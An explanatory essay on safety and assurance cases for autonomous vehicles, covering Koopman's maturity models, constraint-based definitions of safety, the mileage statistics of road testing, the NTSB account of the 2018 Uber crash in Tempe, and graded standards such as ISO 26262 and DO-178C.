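# Inductive and deductive safety cases for autonomous systems

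## What a safety case is, and the staged models of 2022

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for cars, medical devices and nuclear systems, and more recently for driverless vehicles and AI models.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. These disasters led to the recommendation that somebody should have to argue explicitly that a dangerous system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes stricter cases, dates the "structured safety case" to the 1970s. Whoever wrote one had to explain how the design, the checks and the tests combine to ensure safety. In the 1990s engineers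 began to organise that explanation around explicit claims, and they developed notations for drawing it as a tree, such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). An argument that covers security or some other property is usually called an "assurance case". The GSN standard's definition, as quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), requires a compelling argument that a system "will operate as intended", which can cover any property.

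### The parts of a case

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a real crash that helps illustrate the vocabulary. A robotaxi was following a bus with a pivot in the middle. The software tracked the front half of the bus but discarded its own detections of the back half, and the car drove into the back half.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is that the car misjudges where the vehicle ahead of it ends. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, multiplies severity by frequency, so a common scrape and a rare fatal collision can be equal risks.

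A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for instance "the car keeps a safe distance from any vehicle in front". Evidence is a record of something observed: say, logs of ten thousand test runs behind other vehicles. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the logs to the claim, and in this example it would have to explain why those ten thousand runs stand in for every vehicle the car will ever follow. If no articulated bus was among them, the logs can be flawless and the claim still false. (The claim and the logs are made up for illustration. Only the crash is real.)

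A full case is a tree of such steps, with evidence at the leaves and "the system is acceptably safe" at the top. Nearly every tree includes a step from "the design deals with each of these hazards" to "the system is safe." That step holds only if the list of hazards is complete, so Rushby requires the case to establish that the search for hazards found all of them.

Writers on safety cases use "deductive" and "inductive" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

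- **The logic of a single step.** A step of argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is inductive if the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.
- **What the whole case assumes.** Philip Koopman uses "deductive" for a safety case whose authors assume that they know the requirements and the operating environment completely. His inductive case allows for hazards nobody has listed, and its authors check and correct it against data from the field.

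*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that most safety cases mix deductive and inductive steps. Readers cannot tell from this mixture whether a case's writers believe their list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if at all possible, but they also demand a systematic search for reasons to doubt the case, so they do not clearly favour Koopman's deductive case. An engineer could write a case in which every step is deductive, include "we have listed every hazard" among the premises, and then monitor the vehicles on the road in case that premise is false. In Koopman's vocabulary, such a case would lean towards the inductive.

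### Nine steps from a workshop talk

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving vehicles for about thirty years and originated UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. On 1 March 2022 he posted notes from a short position talk he had given at a workshop. He suggested that safety and security mature in much the same way, especially for autonomous systems, and that each of the following steps is in some sense more mature than the one before it.

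1. Get the system to work. Safety and security can wait.
2. Get it to work almost all the time, and treat that as safety or security. A "safe" vehicle is then one that doesn't hit things, and a "secure" system is one that survives the usual stream of automated attacks.
3. Fix problems by brute force: fly, crash, fix, fly again. On the ground, drive instead of fly.
4. Write down best practices in the manner of a building code, which tells people how to build the system. With the code comes what Koopman calls a "useful fiction": that the developers have fully characterised the requirements and the environment, and that the code will always work. Any failure is then an embarrassment, because it contradicts the fiction.
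5. As the system matures, complain about shutdowns triggered by false alarms. Koopman's aside is that a system with such alarms may feel troubled but is a good deal safer than one that runs on, oblivious to its weaknesses.
6. Begin to permit exceptions to the code, where somebody can argue that the result is equally safe or secure.
7. Move to full deductive assurance cases, which go beyond the code. The fiction of complete knowledge stays in place.
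8. Start operating in more open environments, and admit that nobody really understood the requirements or the environment. Developers now spend much of their time on problems that expose defects in the safety case: it doesn't match the world, or it doesn't even match the system they deployed.
9. Switch to an inductive safety case. Its authors allow for risk from things they don't know about, instrument the system with safety performance indicators (measurements that warn when a claim in the case may be false), and treat incidents as a chance to fix something before anyone gets hurt.

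These nine steps fall into four stages. Steps 1 to 3 are about making the system work. Steps 4 to 6 cover prescriptive rules, which dictate how to build a system or which development activities to carry out. Step 7 is the deductive safety case, and steps 8 and 9 belong to the inductive safety case.

The boundaries between the stages are not sharp. Anyone who argues at step 6 that an exception is as safe as the rule has already written a small safety case. Step 8 is also hard to place, because the developers still have a deductive case but keep discovering that it is wrong. It is grouped with the inductive stage because at this step they stop claiming complete knowledge.

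Koopman attaches the same fiction to the building code and to the deductive case. On his account, a developer can move from following rules at step 6 to writing a sophisticated argument at step 7 without becoming any more honest about what the developer doesn't know. That change comes between steps 7 and 8.

Koopman calls his nine-step path brief and informal. He names no companies, gives no dates and does not follow any one industry through the steps. Some entries, particularly the complaints about false alarms, read more like wry recollections than stages in a theory. The path is a practitioner's observation and should not be cited as a tested account of how industries develop, but it is specific enough to compare with their histories and see where it fits badly.

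### The pyramid and the hierarchy of needs

Seven weeks later, Koopman published a different model in *Maturity Levels for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2022). He kept having conversations in which people meant very different things by "safe", so he tried to sort the meanings into a pyramid of seven levels. The model uses the term "operational design domain", which means the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate.

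| Level, from the bottom up | What it involves | Standard Koopman mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic driving | The vehicle gets through a funding demonstration in a defined environment without hitting anything | |
| Defensive driving | The vehicle drives expertly and stays out of situations that raise the risk | |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers analyse and reduce risks beyond driving itself, such as malfunctions and forced exits from the operational design domain | ISO 26262, for its method of hazard analysis |
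| Functional safety | Redundancy and a principled degree of rigour against technical faults | ISO 26262 |
| Safety of the intended functionality | Gaps in the requirements, limits of sensors, peculiarities of machine learning | ISO 21448 |
| System safety | The whole life cycle, with a safety case to show that safety is acceptable | ANSI/UL 4600 |
| Just culture | The organisation keeps improving its work on all the other levels, and does so without hunting for someone to blame | |

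The inspiration was the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people see to food before self-esteem. Koopman notes that a company whose vehicle crashes every hundred metres will not win its next round of funding by worrying about the details of lifecycle support. He therefore expects companies to work through the levels in order, but he thinks this isn't good enough. A company that wants to operate at scale has to address all the levels concurrently, and the measure of its maturity is the highest level that is active together with the rest.

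There is therefore a tension in the 2022 post between a prediction about what start-ups do and a demand about what they ought to do. By the following spring, the demand was part of the hierarchy's title. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a talk at MIT, presented a "Hierarchy of Concurrent Safety Needs". The hierarchy was also printed in SAE Update's *How safe is safe enough for autonomous vehicles* (2023), where its caption requires vehicles to satisfy the needs at the same time. That version has eight layers. The new layer, "sociotechnical", represents stakeholders' expectations and sits between system safety and just culture, while security now runs alongside the whole stack. Both changes address comments on the 2022 post, where the places of cybersecurity and of groups such as regulators and insurers had been open questions. Another comment was that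 functional safety might belong lower down, since established carmakers tend to do it early and newcomers don't. Koopman thought the order might just depend on a company's history, and he did not change it in 2023.

A developer following the nine-step path is meant to leave many of the earlier steps behind. By step 9, nobody should still confuse "works in the common cases" with "safe" or pretend to have complete knowledge. By contrast, every level of the pyramid remains necessary, so even a company with a good culture still needs a vehicle that avoids collisions.

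The two models also track different things, so their stages don't line up. The path follows what developers admit they don't know, while the pyramid sorts kinds of work. On the path, full deductive cases come before the admission that the requirements were incomplete, but in the pyramid, the level that deals with incomplete requirements lies below the level with the safety case. The conflict is milder than it looks, because ISO 26262 contains its own safety case, restricted to functional safety. Still, it is a reason not to use either model as a timetable. A company that used the March path this way could put off thinking about unknown hazards until the last step, with prototypes already on public streets, whereas Koopman's MIT talk includes safety during road testing among the elements of acceptable deployment.

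### Safety as a set of constraints

Both models of 2022 largely keep the existing meaning of "safe". ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen report that, in practice, carmakers identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, reduce it until no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and then deem the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the net risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600 is broader because it covers overall risk and also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

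Koopman and Widen think that this way of defining safety worked because a human driver handled much of what safety requires. The driver coped with surprises, noticed when conditions had become too bad to continue, accommodated what other people were doing on the road, and was legally and ethically accountable. Without a driver, these responsibilities fall to the vehicle and the company behind it. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. No report definitively showed that a person came to harm, and often the robotaxi had only stopped, which was the cautious choice as far as its own driving was concerned. Such incidents are hard to count as a safety problem under a definition based on injuries from malfunctions.

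Their replacement is a chain of definitions:

- A *loss* is any adverse outcome, including negative effects on society at large.
- *Risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders.
- A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system.
- A *safety case* argues that engineering work has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints.
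- A system is *acceptable* if it meets all of them, as its safety case shows.

The definition of a safety case deliberately no longer includes the phrase about a given environment. If the vehicle is safe only in dry weather, the case has to show who or what keeps it off the road in the rain.

Defining safety as low total risk, rather than as a set of constraints, lets a designer accept an increase in one risk as long as another shrinks by more. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks how a design team would even assign a consequence to blocking a fire engine so that it could be included in the total. A simple constraint can instead require the vehicle to pull out of the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever the software's estimate of the collision risk.

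Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, pushes the point with a thought experiment. Every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths drop from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every one of the dead is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, killed by a speeding robotaxi that had run a red light. He doesn't expect anything like it to happen. The example is there to show that a lower total can be unacceptable. His own list of constraints has eight entries:

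- statistical harm no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles
- the ability to avoid mishaps about as well as a competent commercial driver
- no substantive shift of risk onto an identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to a recall
- obedience to road rules, with justified exceptions
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver the licence
- conformance to industry safety and security standards
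- no worsening of the risk of the transport system as a whole

Each has a threshold, and falling short on any one is disqualifying, however good the results on the others. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, in 2025 that once every threshold has been met, designers may optimise for whatever they like, whether safety or profit.

In March 2022 the inductive case, the highest stage, added an allowance for undiscovered hazards and a means of catching them in the field. Under the later definitions, a company could do both well, show fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and still not have an acceptable system because its cars keep stopping in front of firehouses. The case now has to cover the cars' conduct and the distribution of harm, as well as the amount of harm.

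The hierarchy of needs becomes flatter. Defensive driving, the second level of the pyramid, becomes one of eight constraints, and conformance to standards covers much of the pyramid's middle. Stakeholders' expectations, a single layer near the top in 2023, become the source of every requirement. Culture arguably keeps its place. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman wants companies to give first priority to meeting a baseline of stakeholder requirements, no matter what, and to being honest about whether they are meeting them. They may trade safety beyond that baseline against cost.

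Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some constraints might reduce a system's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will find that hard to accept. Koopman's reply is mostly about what the public will tolerate, and his evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from one company. Cruise, a robotaxi company, had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though the company claimed, based on its data, a dramatic advantage over human drivers. The individual thresholds are open to dispute too. A reader of the "safe enough" essay objected to the constraint on the transport system as a whole, arguing that if robotaxis let people make trips they could not make before, the value of those trips has to be weighed against the added risk.

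The new safety case requires a comprehensive set of constraints, which raises a harder problem. The deductive case rested on a complete list of hazards, and it is not clear why anybody should be better at completing a list of constraints. Koopman and Widen concede that some requirements cannot be known in advance, such as those that courts have yet to set. Their definition of safety engineering includes feedback from the field over the system's whole life, and Koopman adds that companies must adopt new safety requirements as experience reveals them. Developers can therefore only treat the list of constraints as provisional.

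## Making the system work and fixing what fails

In the first three steps of Koopman's path, from getting the machine to run to repairing it after each crash, developers learn mostly from failure. Nobody has written a safety case yet, so the reason for believing the system is safe is that it has run for a while without serious trouble.

### Fly, fix, fly

Early aviation developed by making the system work and fixing what failed. In 1908 a propeller failed on a Wright Flyer and the fragments damaged the aircraft. The crash injured Orville Wright and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. *Safety expertise matters more than you might think* (Graydon, 2023) begins a short history of remedies with this crash. Engineers first tried to make better parts, but perfect parts proved impossible, so they added redundant ones. Piston engines failed often, but an aeroplane with more engines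 than it needs can keep flying after one fails. Redundancy goes further than better parts because it works without anyone knowing in advance which engine will fail.

*The History of System Safety* describes how designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the problem and flew it again. This routine became known as "fly-fix-fly", and it worked best for aircraft that flew low and slowly.

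AFGROW, a site about software for predicting crack growth, recounts how two American B-47 bombers broke up in the air after their lower wing skins failed, one with 2,070 flying hours and the other with 2,418. While investigators were still working on those two, three more were lost, with 1,129, 1,265 and 1,419 hours. The first two losses were therefore not evidence that the wings were safe for 2,000 hours. A huge effort to find the origins of the fatigue followed. It went well beyond repairing the last failure, and engineers had to develop ways of measuring the loads the aircraft met in service.

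Nuclear weapons and space travel had to be safe the first time, so even a quick repair after an accident would come too late. *The History of System Safety* traces the discipline of system safety to this problem, and the discipline got a US military standard, MIL-STD-882, in the 1960s. System safety practitioners look for hazards in the design before anyone operates the system, instead of relying mainly on the first accident to reveal them.

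Computer security has a counterpart called "penetrate and patch", in which a team of friendly attackers breaks into a system, the developers close the hole, and the team tries again. As in aviation, closing one hole gives the developers little idea of how many remain. A rare flaw in an aircraft can lie dormant for years because the conditions that trigger it seldom arise, but an attacker who discovers a rare flaw in a computer system can trigger it at will. A long period without incidents is therefore even weaker evidence of security than of safety.

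### Miles and disengagements

Developers of automated cars took up the same routine on public roads, with a trained operator in the driver's seat to catch the failures. They also used the results to persuade outsiders, and presented test-driving data to Congress, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years, with eleven crashes, two involving injury and none involving a death.

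The other popular number was the count of disengagements, the times when the operator takes control or the automation gives it up. Each one gives engineers a possible problem to investigate. Uber's test cars had a tablet that showed two buttons for ten seconds after an operator took over. One was for potentially hazardous situations, and the other was for when the car had merely done something odd. Developers could then work out what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in.

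The number of disengagements is much less useful as a measure of safety. The car looks worse if a cautious operator takes over early and better if the operator isn't paying attention. A company can improve its miles per disengagement by fixing its software, choosing easier roads or telling operators to wait a little longer before taking over, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which it did.

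### How much testing alone can show

Miles driven are a better measure, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can prove. Suppose that a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, independently of all the other miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *F*, you need enough miles that a car with rate *F* would get through them cleanly only 5% of the time:

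(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *F*) is about −*F* when *F* is small. Equivalently, after *n* miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using that rate for *F* gives about 275 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google's 1.3 million miles without a death supported an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly two hundred times the human rate. Paddock said in a statement reported by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions.

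Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car must drive to show that it is no worse than a human driver, assuming it never has a fatal failure. This takes fewer miles than the other two goals they considered, which were to estimate the failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
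|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the number of failures a tester has to see. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer car would take longer to measure because it would have fewer failures to count.

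*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) made this argument before there were automated cars, for systems such as aircraft controls. If the chance of failure has to be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. A single test unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed, and ten thousand units in parallel would still need 114 years. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 per ten million hours, some 2,700 times the failure rate allowed in the aircraft example, which is why a large taxi fleet can get anywhere near the required distance.

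Butler and Finelli also considered the objection that developers fix the bugs they find. Each fix produces a new program, and the old program's test record doesn't carry over to it. A tester can leave the last bug in place and keep the record, or remove it and rely on a "reliability growth model", which extrapolates from how fast the program has been improving. Butler and Finelli tried such a model on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions, with most of the gain at the start. They extended the trend to one failure per billion hours, assuming a slow system that processes one input a minute. To reach that rate, testers would have to remove about 17 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take some 22 billion test cases. Running those cases would take 42 years, even at a thousand times operating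 speed. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion about very high reliability in 1993. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite their work in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, which applies the argument to self-driving cars. They add that fly-fix-fly typically assumes that repairing one fault never introduces another, which is implausible for software. And if the software contains many bugs that each show up rarely, road testing will not find them all.

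Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that the mileage calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. That is fair, but with the blog's own figures the correction lowers the human failure rate by about 8%, so the developer would need roughly 300 million miles instead of 275 million. The blog's more important objection is that the calculation ignores correlations between types of crash. A fleet that rarely injures anyone probably kills fewer people too, so injury data should reduce the number of miles needed. The size of the reduction depends on whether the car's crashes resemble human ones, and they may not, since one robotaxi drove into the back half of a bus it had already detected.

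By 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, claimed about 170 million miles. That exceeds every entry in the table's injury and crash columns but none in its deaths column. If no one had died, 3/*n* would give an upper bound of 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of 1.09. But Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, regardless of fault. With two events, the bound rises to about 6.3/*n*, or 3.7 per 100 million miles. The gap between that bound and the observed rate of about 1.2 reflects the uncertainty that remains after 170 million miles.

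Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody can "drive their way to safety" still holds for deaths. For injuries and ordinary crashes, a big fleet can now gather the statistics, though only by operating at scale first. Both comparisons also assume that the fleet's miles represent the roads on which human drivers set the benchmark, and that software updates during those miles have not changed the risk.

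### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

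| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
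| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and with them most of the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, the design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software could have predicted her path only after tracking her consistently as a pedestrian for a while.

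At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to then do nothing for one second, while either the software checked whether the hazard was real or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

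After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking within its programmed limit of 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. The Volvo could manage about 9. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. So the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

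On Koopman's path, complaints about false alarms come at step 5, when developers already have a building code. Uber faced the problem much earlier and dealt with it by delaying the response to every alarm, including real ones.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. A manufacturer's simulation with ideal sensors deserves some suspicion, but a British research centre got similar results with a crash dummy on a closed course.

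That left only the operator to prevent the collision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip, and she looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture.

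I would not read "probable cause" as settling who or what made the test unsafe, because the agency's own account of complacency implicates the method. People are very bad at supervising automation that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves. A developer who goes from step 1, a car that works, to step 2, a car that works almost all the time, therefore weakens the human supervision that was supposed to make step 3 tolerable. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, although between April 2017 and February 2018 it had exposed 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

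The group had over a thousand employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for this along with other duties.

Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if all those runs had been autonomous and free of deaths, the 3/*n* rule would only have bounded the risk at about one death in 17,000 runs. But Uber didn't need statistics to find this hazard. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Uber still put the car on the road with software that didn't account for jaywalkers.

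Uber then changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and brake in an emergency even if that could only soften the impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people back in each car and set up a safety department. It returned to public roads in December 2018 with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, on what the NTSB described a year later as a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

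### The case for starting this way

Every later stage depends on this one, because a safety argument has almost no content if the car can't yet follow a lane. Despite their calculations, Kalra and Paddock call extensive testing on public roads essential to developing these vehicles. Engineers can define the conditions that a curtain airbag will meet and recreate them in a laboratory, but they can't do this for city traffic. The NTSB expects a system under development to contain errors, and directs its criticism at the lack of other layers of protection when those errors surfaced.

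RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that deploying automated cars early might make them as good as the average human sooner, and so save more lives overall. It also warns that public backlash after a crash by an unready car could stop the industry. The balance depends on how fast cars improve from experience on the road, and on how many of the lessons a company could have learned with less risk. The Tempe crash does not support the optimistic view, since what Uber learned from it about jaywalkers was already in its training course.

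Test pilots use a more disciplined version of the same idea, called "envelope expansion", which an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2023) recommends for military AI. Testers begin in the middle of the range of conditions the aircraft was designed for, where they expect the fewest surprises, and move carefully towards the edges. They still learn from failure, but they try to choose where the failures happen. After the crash, Uber set a similar envelope by testing on a 25-mile-an-hour loop.

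Testing a system and fixing its failures well requires some hazard analysis, because somebody has to decide which conditions are mild and how to protect bystanders if that judgement is wrong. Even with careful testing, failures eventually become rare, and the tester can no longer tell from the results when to stop. A month without trouble may mean that the last serious fault is gone, or that the next one will appear only on a wetter road or near a more unusual vehicle. The lessons also stay with the developer who learned them unless somebody turns them into rules that later developers have to follow.

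## Prescriptive rules and integrity levels

At step 4 of Koopman's path, engineers turn the lessons of past failures into a building code that later developers must follow. At steps 5 and 6, they complain about the shutdowns it causes and begin to argue for exceptions. Developers of aircraft and car software have gone through the same steps. Their standards also grade systems by risk and apply the strictest rules to the most dangerous ones.

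### From boilers to software

Around 1772 BC, Babylonian law condemned a builder to death if his badly built house collapsed and killed its owner, but it included no rules on how to build safely. More practical rules came with the steam boiler, which often exploded. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, recounts how the US government helped pay for research into the causes in the 1830s. An act of 1852 then required steamboat owners to test boilers under water pressure and fit a safety valve. Britain similarly required at least two outlets from every mine seam after a pump beam broke at Hartley Colliery in 1862 and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners.

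Professional societies later took over much of the work. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first complete boiler code in 1914, and the code now fills more than 16,000 pages. A builder who follows such a code benefits from research he could never have done himself. Boiler explosions in Britain killed 636 people between 1866 and 1875 but only 185 between 1886 and 1895, although pressures in factory boilers had more than doubled. An 1899 assessment attributed the decline to better design and operation, and to changes such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. It's hard to say how much of the decline was due to the law, since engineering was improving anyway.

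Programs differ from one another far more than boilers do, so detailed design rules, like those for a boiler's rivet holes, are of little use for software. Software standards instead mostly regulate which reviews, analyses and tests developers carry out and what records they keep. Until the late 1970s, certifiers treated aircraft software like a mechanical part and relied on statistical tests. Then programs became so complex that design errors became a concern, and in 1982 the advisory body RTCA issued DO-178, a description of best practice. A 1985 revision led to disputes in which people read the standard too literally, and some rejected any order of development except the traditional one. Users generally didn't understand why the standard's requirements existed. The 1992 version listed objectives, and DO-178C, issued in 2011, kept most of that text.

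IEC 61508, an international standard from the late 1990s, covers electronic safety systems in many industries. It assigns each safety function an integrity level, which sets the required rigour according to the risk. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million. The level also determines which software techniques the standard recommends. ISO 26262 adapted this approach for cars in 2011.

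Security standards also adopted grades. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, with classes from D up to A1. The international Common Criteria later separated what a product is supposed to protect against from how rigorously evaluators check it, which is graded from 1 to 7. A vendor could therefore earn a respectable grade by assuming that the product's users were not hostile. Organisations also use control checklists, such as Special Publication 800-53 from the US standards institute NIST. An agency rates a system's potential impact as low, moderate or high and starts from the matching list of controls.

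Graydon and Holloway report in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the Common Criteria have been criticised for having little apparent effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities. Part of the difficulty is commercial. Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, observes that the market has not favoured investment in highly assured software except where the public demanded it.

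### A braking fault under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A, the least strict, to D. The grade is called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, and engineers derive it from three ratings:

- *Severity* is how badly the hazard could hurt people, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 to E4. A situation that arises on almost every drive gets E4.
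- *Controllability* is how easily the driver, or somebody else involved, can avoid the harm. C0 means that people can generally control the situation. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers would manage, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

The standard gives the results in a table, but you can get them by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

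Suppose that a fault removes the power assistance from the brakes as a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The pedal still works, but the driver has to push much harder. The car could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Drivers brake for people or traffic on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. If trials suggest that about 95% of drivers would push hard enough in time, the controllability is C2. The sum is 9, so the hazard gets ASIL C. (The ratings are made up for illustration.)

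Engineers assign this rating in the concept phase, Part 3 of the standard. Autonomous Vehicle International's *An Overview of Road Vehicles Functional Safety ISO 26262* lists system, hardware and software design as the next three parts, where the grade determines the work engineers do. For random hardware failures, ASIL D sets a target rate below one per 100 million hours. Software has no target rate, but a higher grade changes which methods the standard recommends and how strongly. For example, the standard highly recommends a demanding kind of test coverage called MC/DC at ASIL D, but only recommends it at lower grades. MC/DC requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

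Without a driver, nobody can push the pedal harder, so controllability becomes C3 and the sum rises to 10. A fault that 99% of drivers could have handled therefore moves up two grades, from ASIL B to ASIL D.

The biggest change is to faults that previously had no grade. If the brakes weaken slightly and gradually, practically every driver automatically presses a little harder, so engineers might rate this C0. Without a driver, the same fault is rated ASIL D at the same severity and exposure. A developer who automates an existing car therefore can't just recalculate the grades in the old hazard analysis, because it may omit problems that every driver handled.

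Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard's controllability without counting the car's own safety mechanisms, so the rating doesn't improve if a computer can take over the driver's part, for example by switching to a second braking system. Engineers can instead split an ASIL D requirement between two channels and develop each to the requirements for ASIL B, provided that the channels are sufficiently independent, which includes showing that one event won't disable both.

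Even a complete set of grades leaves out important decisions. Graydon and Holloway point out that ISO 26262 applies to an electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, though the decision to fit one might matter more for safety. The standard also deals with faults, but a car without faults can still misjudge what is in front of it, particularly if its perception system learns from data. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, interprets the "absence of unreasonable risk" as meaning that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and compares this to describing food as non-toxic rather than edible.

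### Counting objectives in DO-178C

The grade of aircraft software depends on the worst failure it could contribute to. The probabilities in this table come from the rules for aircraft systems, and the objectives come from DO-178C.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Allowed probability per hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 |
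| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 5 |

An objective is something the developer has to achieve, such as accurate and consistent requirements. Independence means that people outside the development team check whether the objective has been met. Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety, has no objectives.

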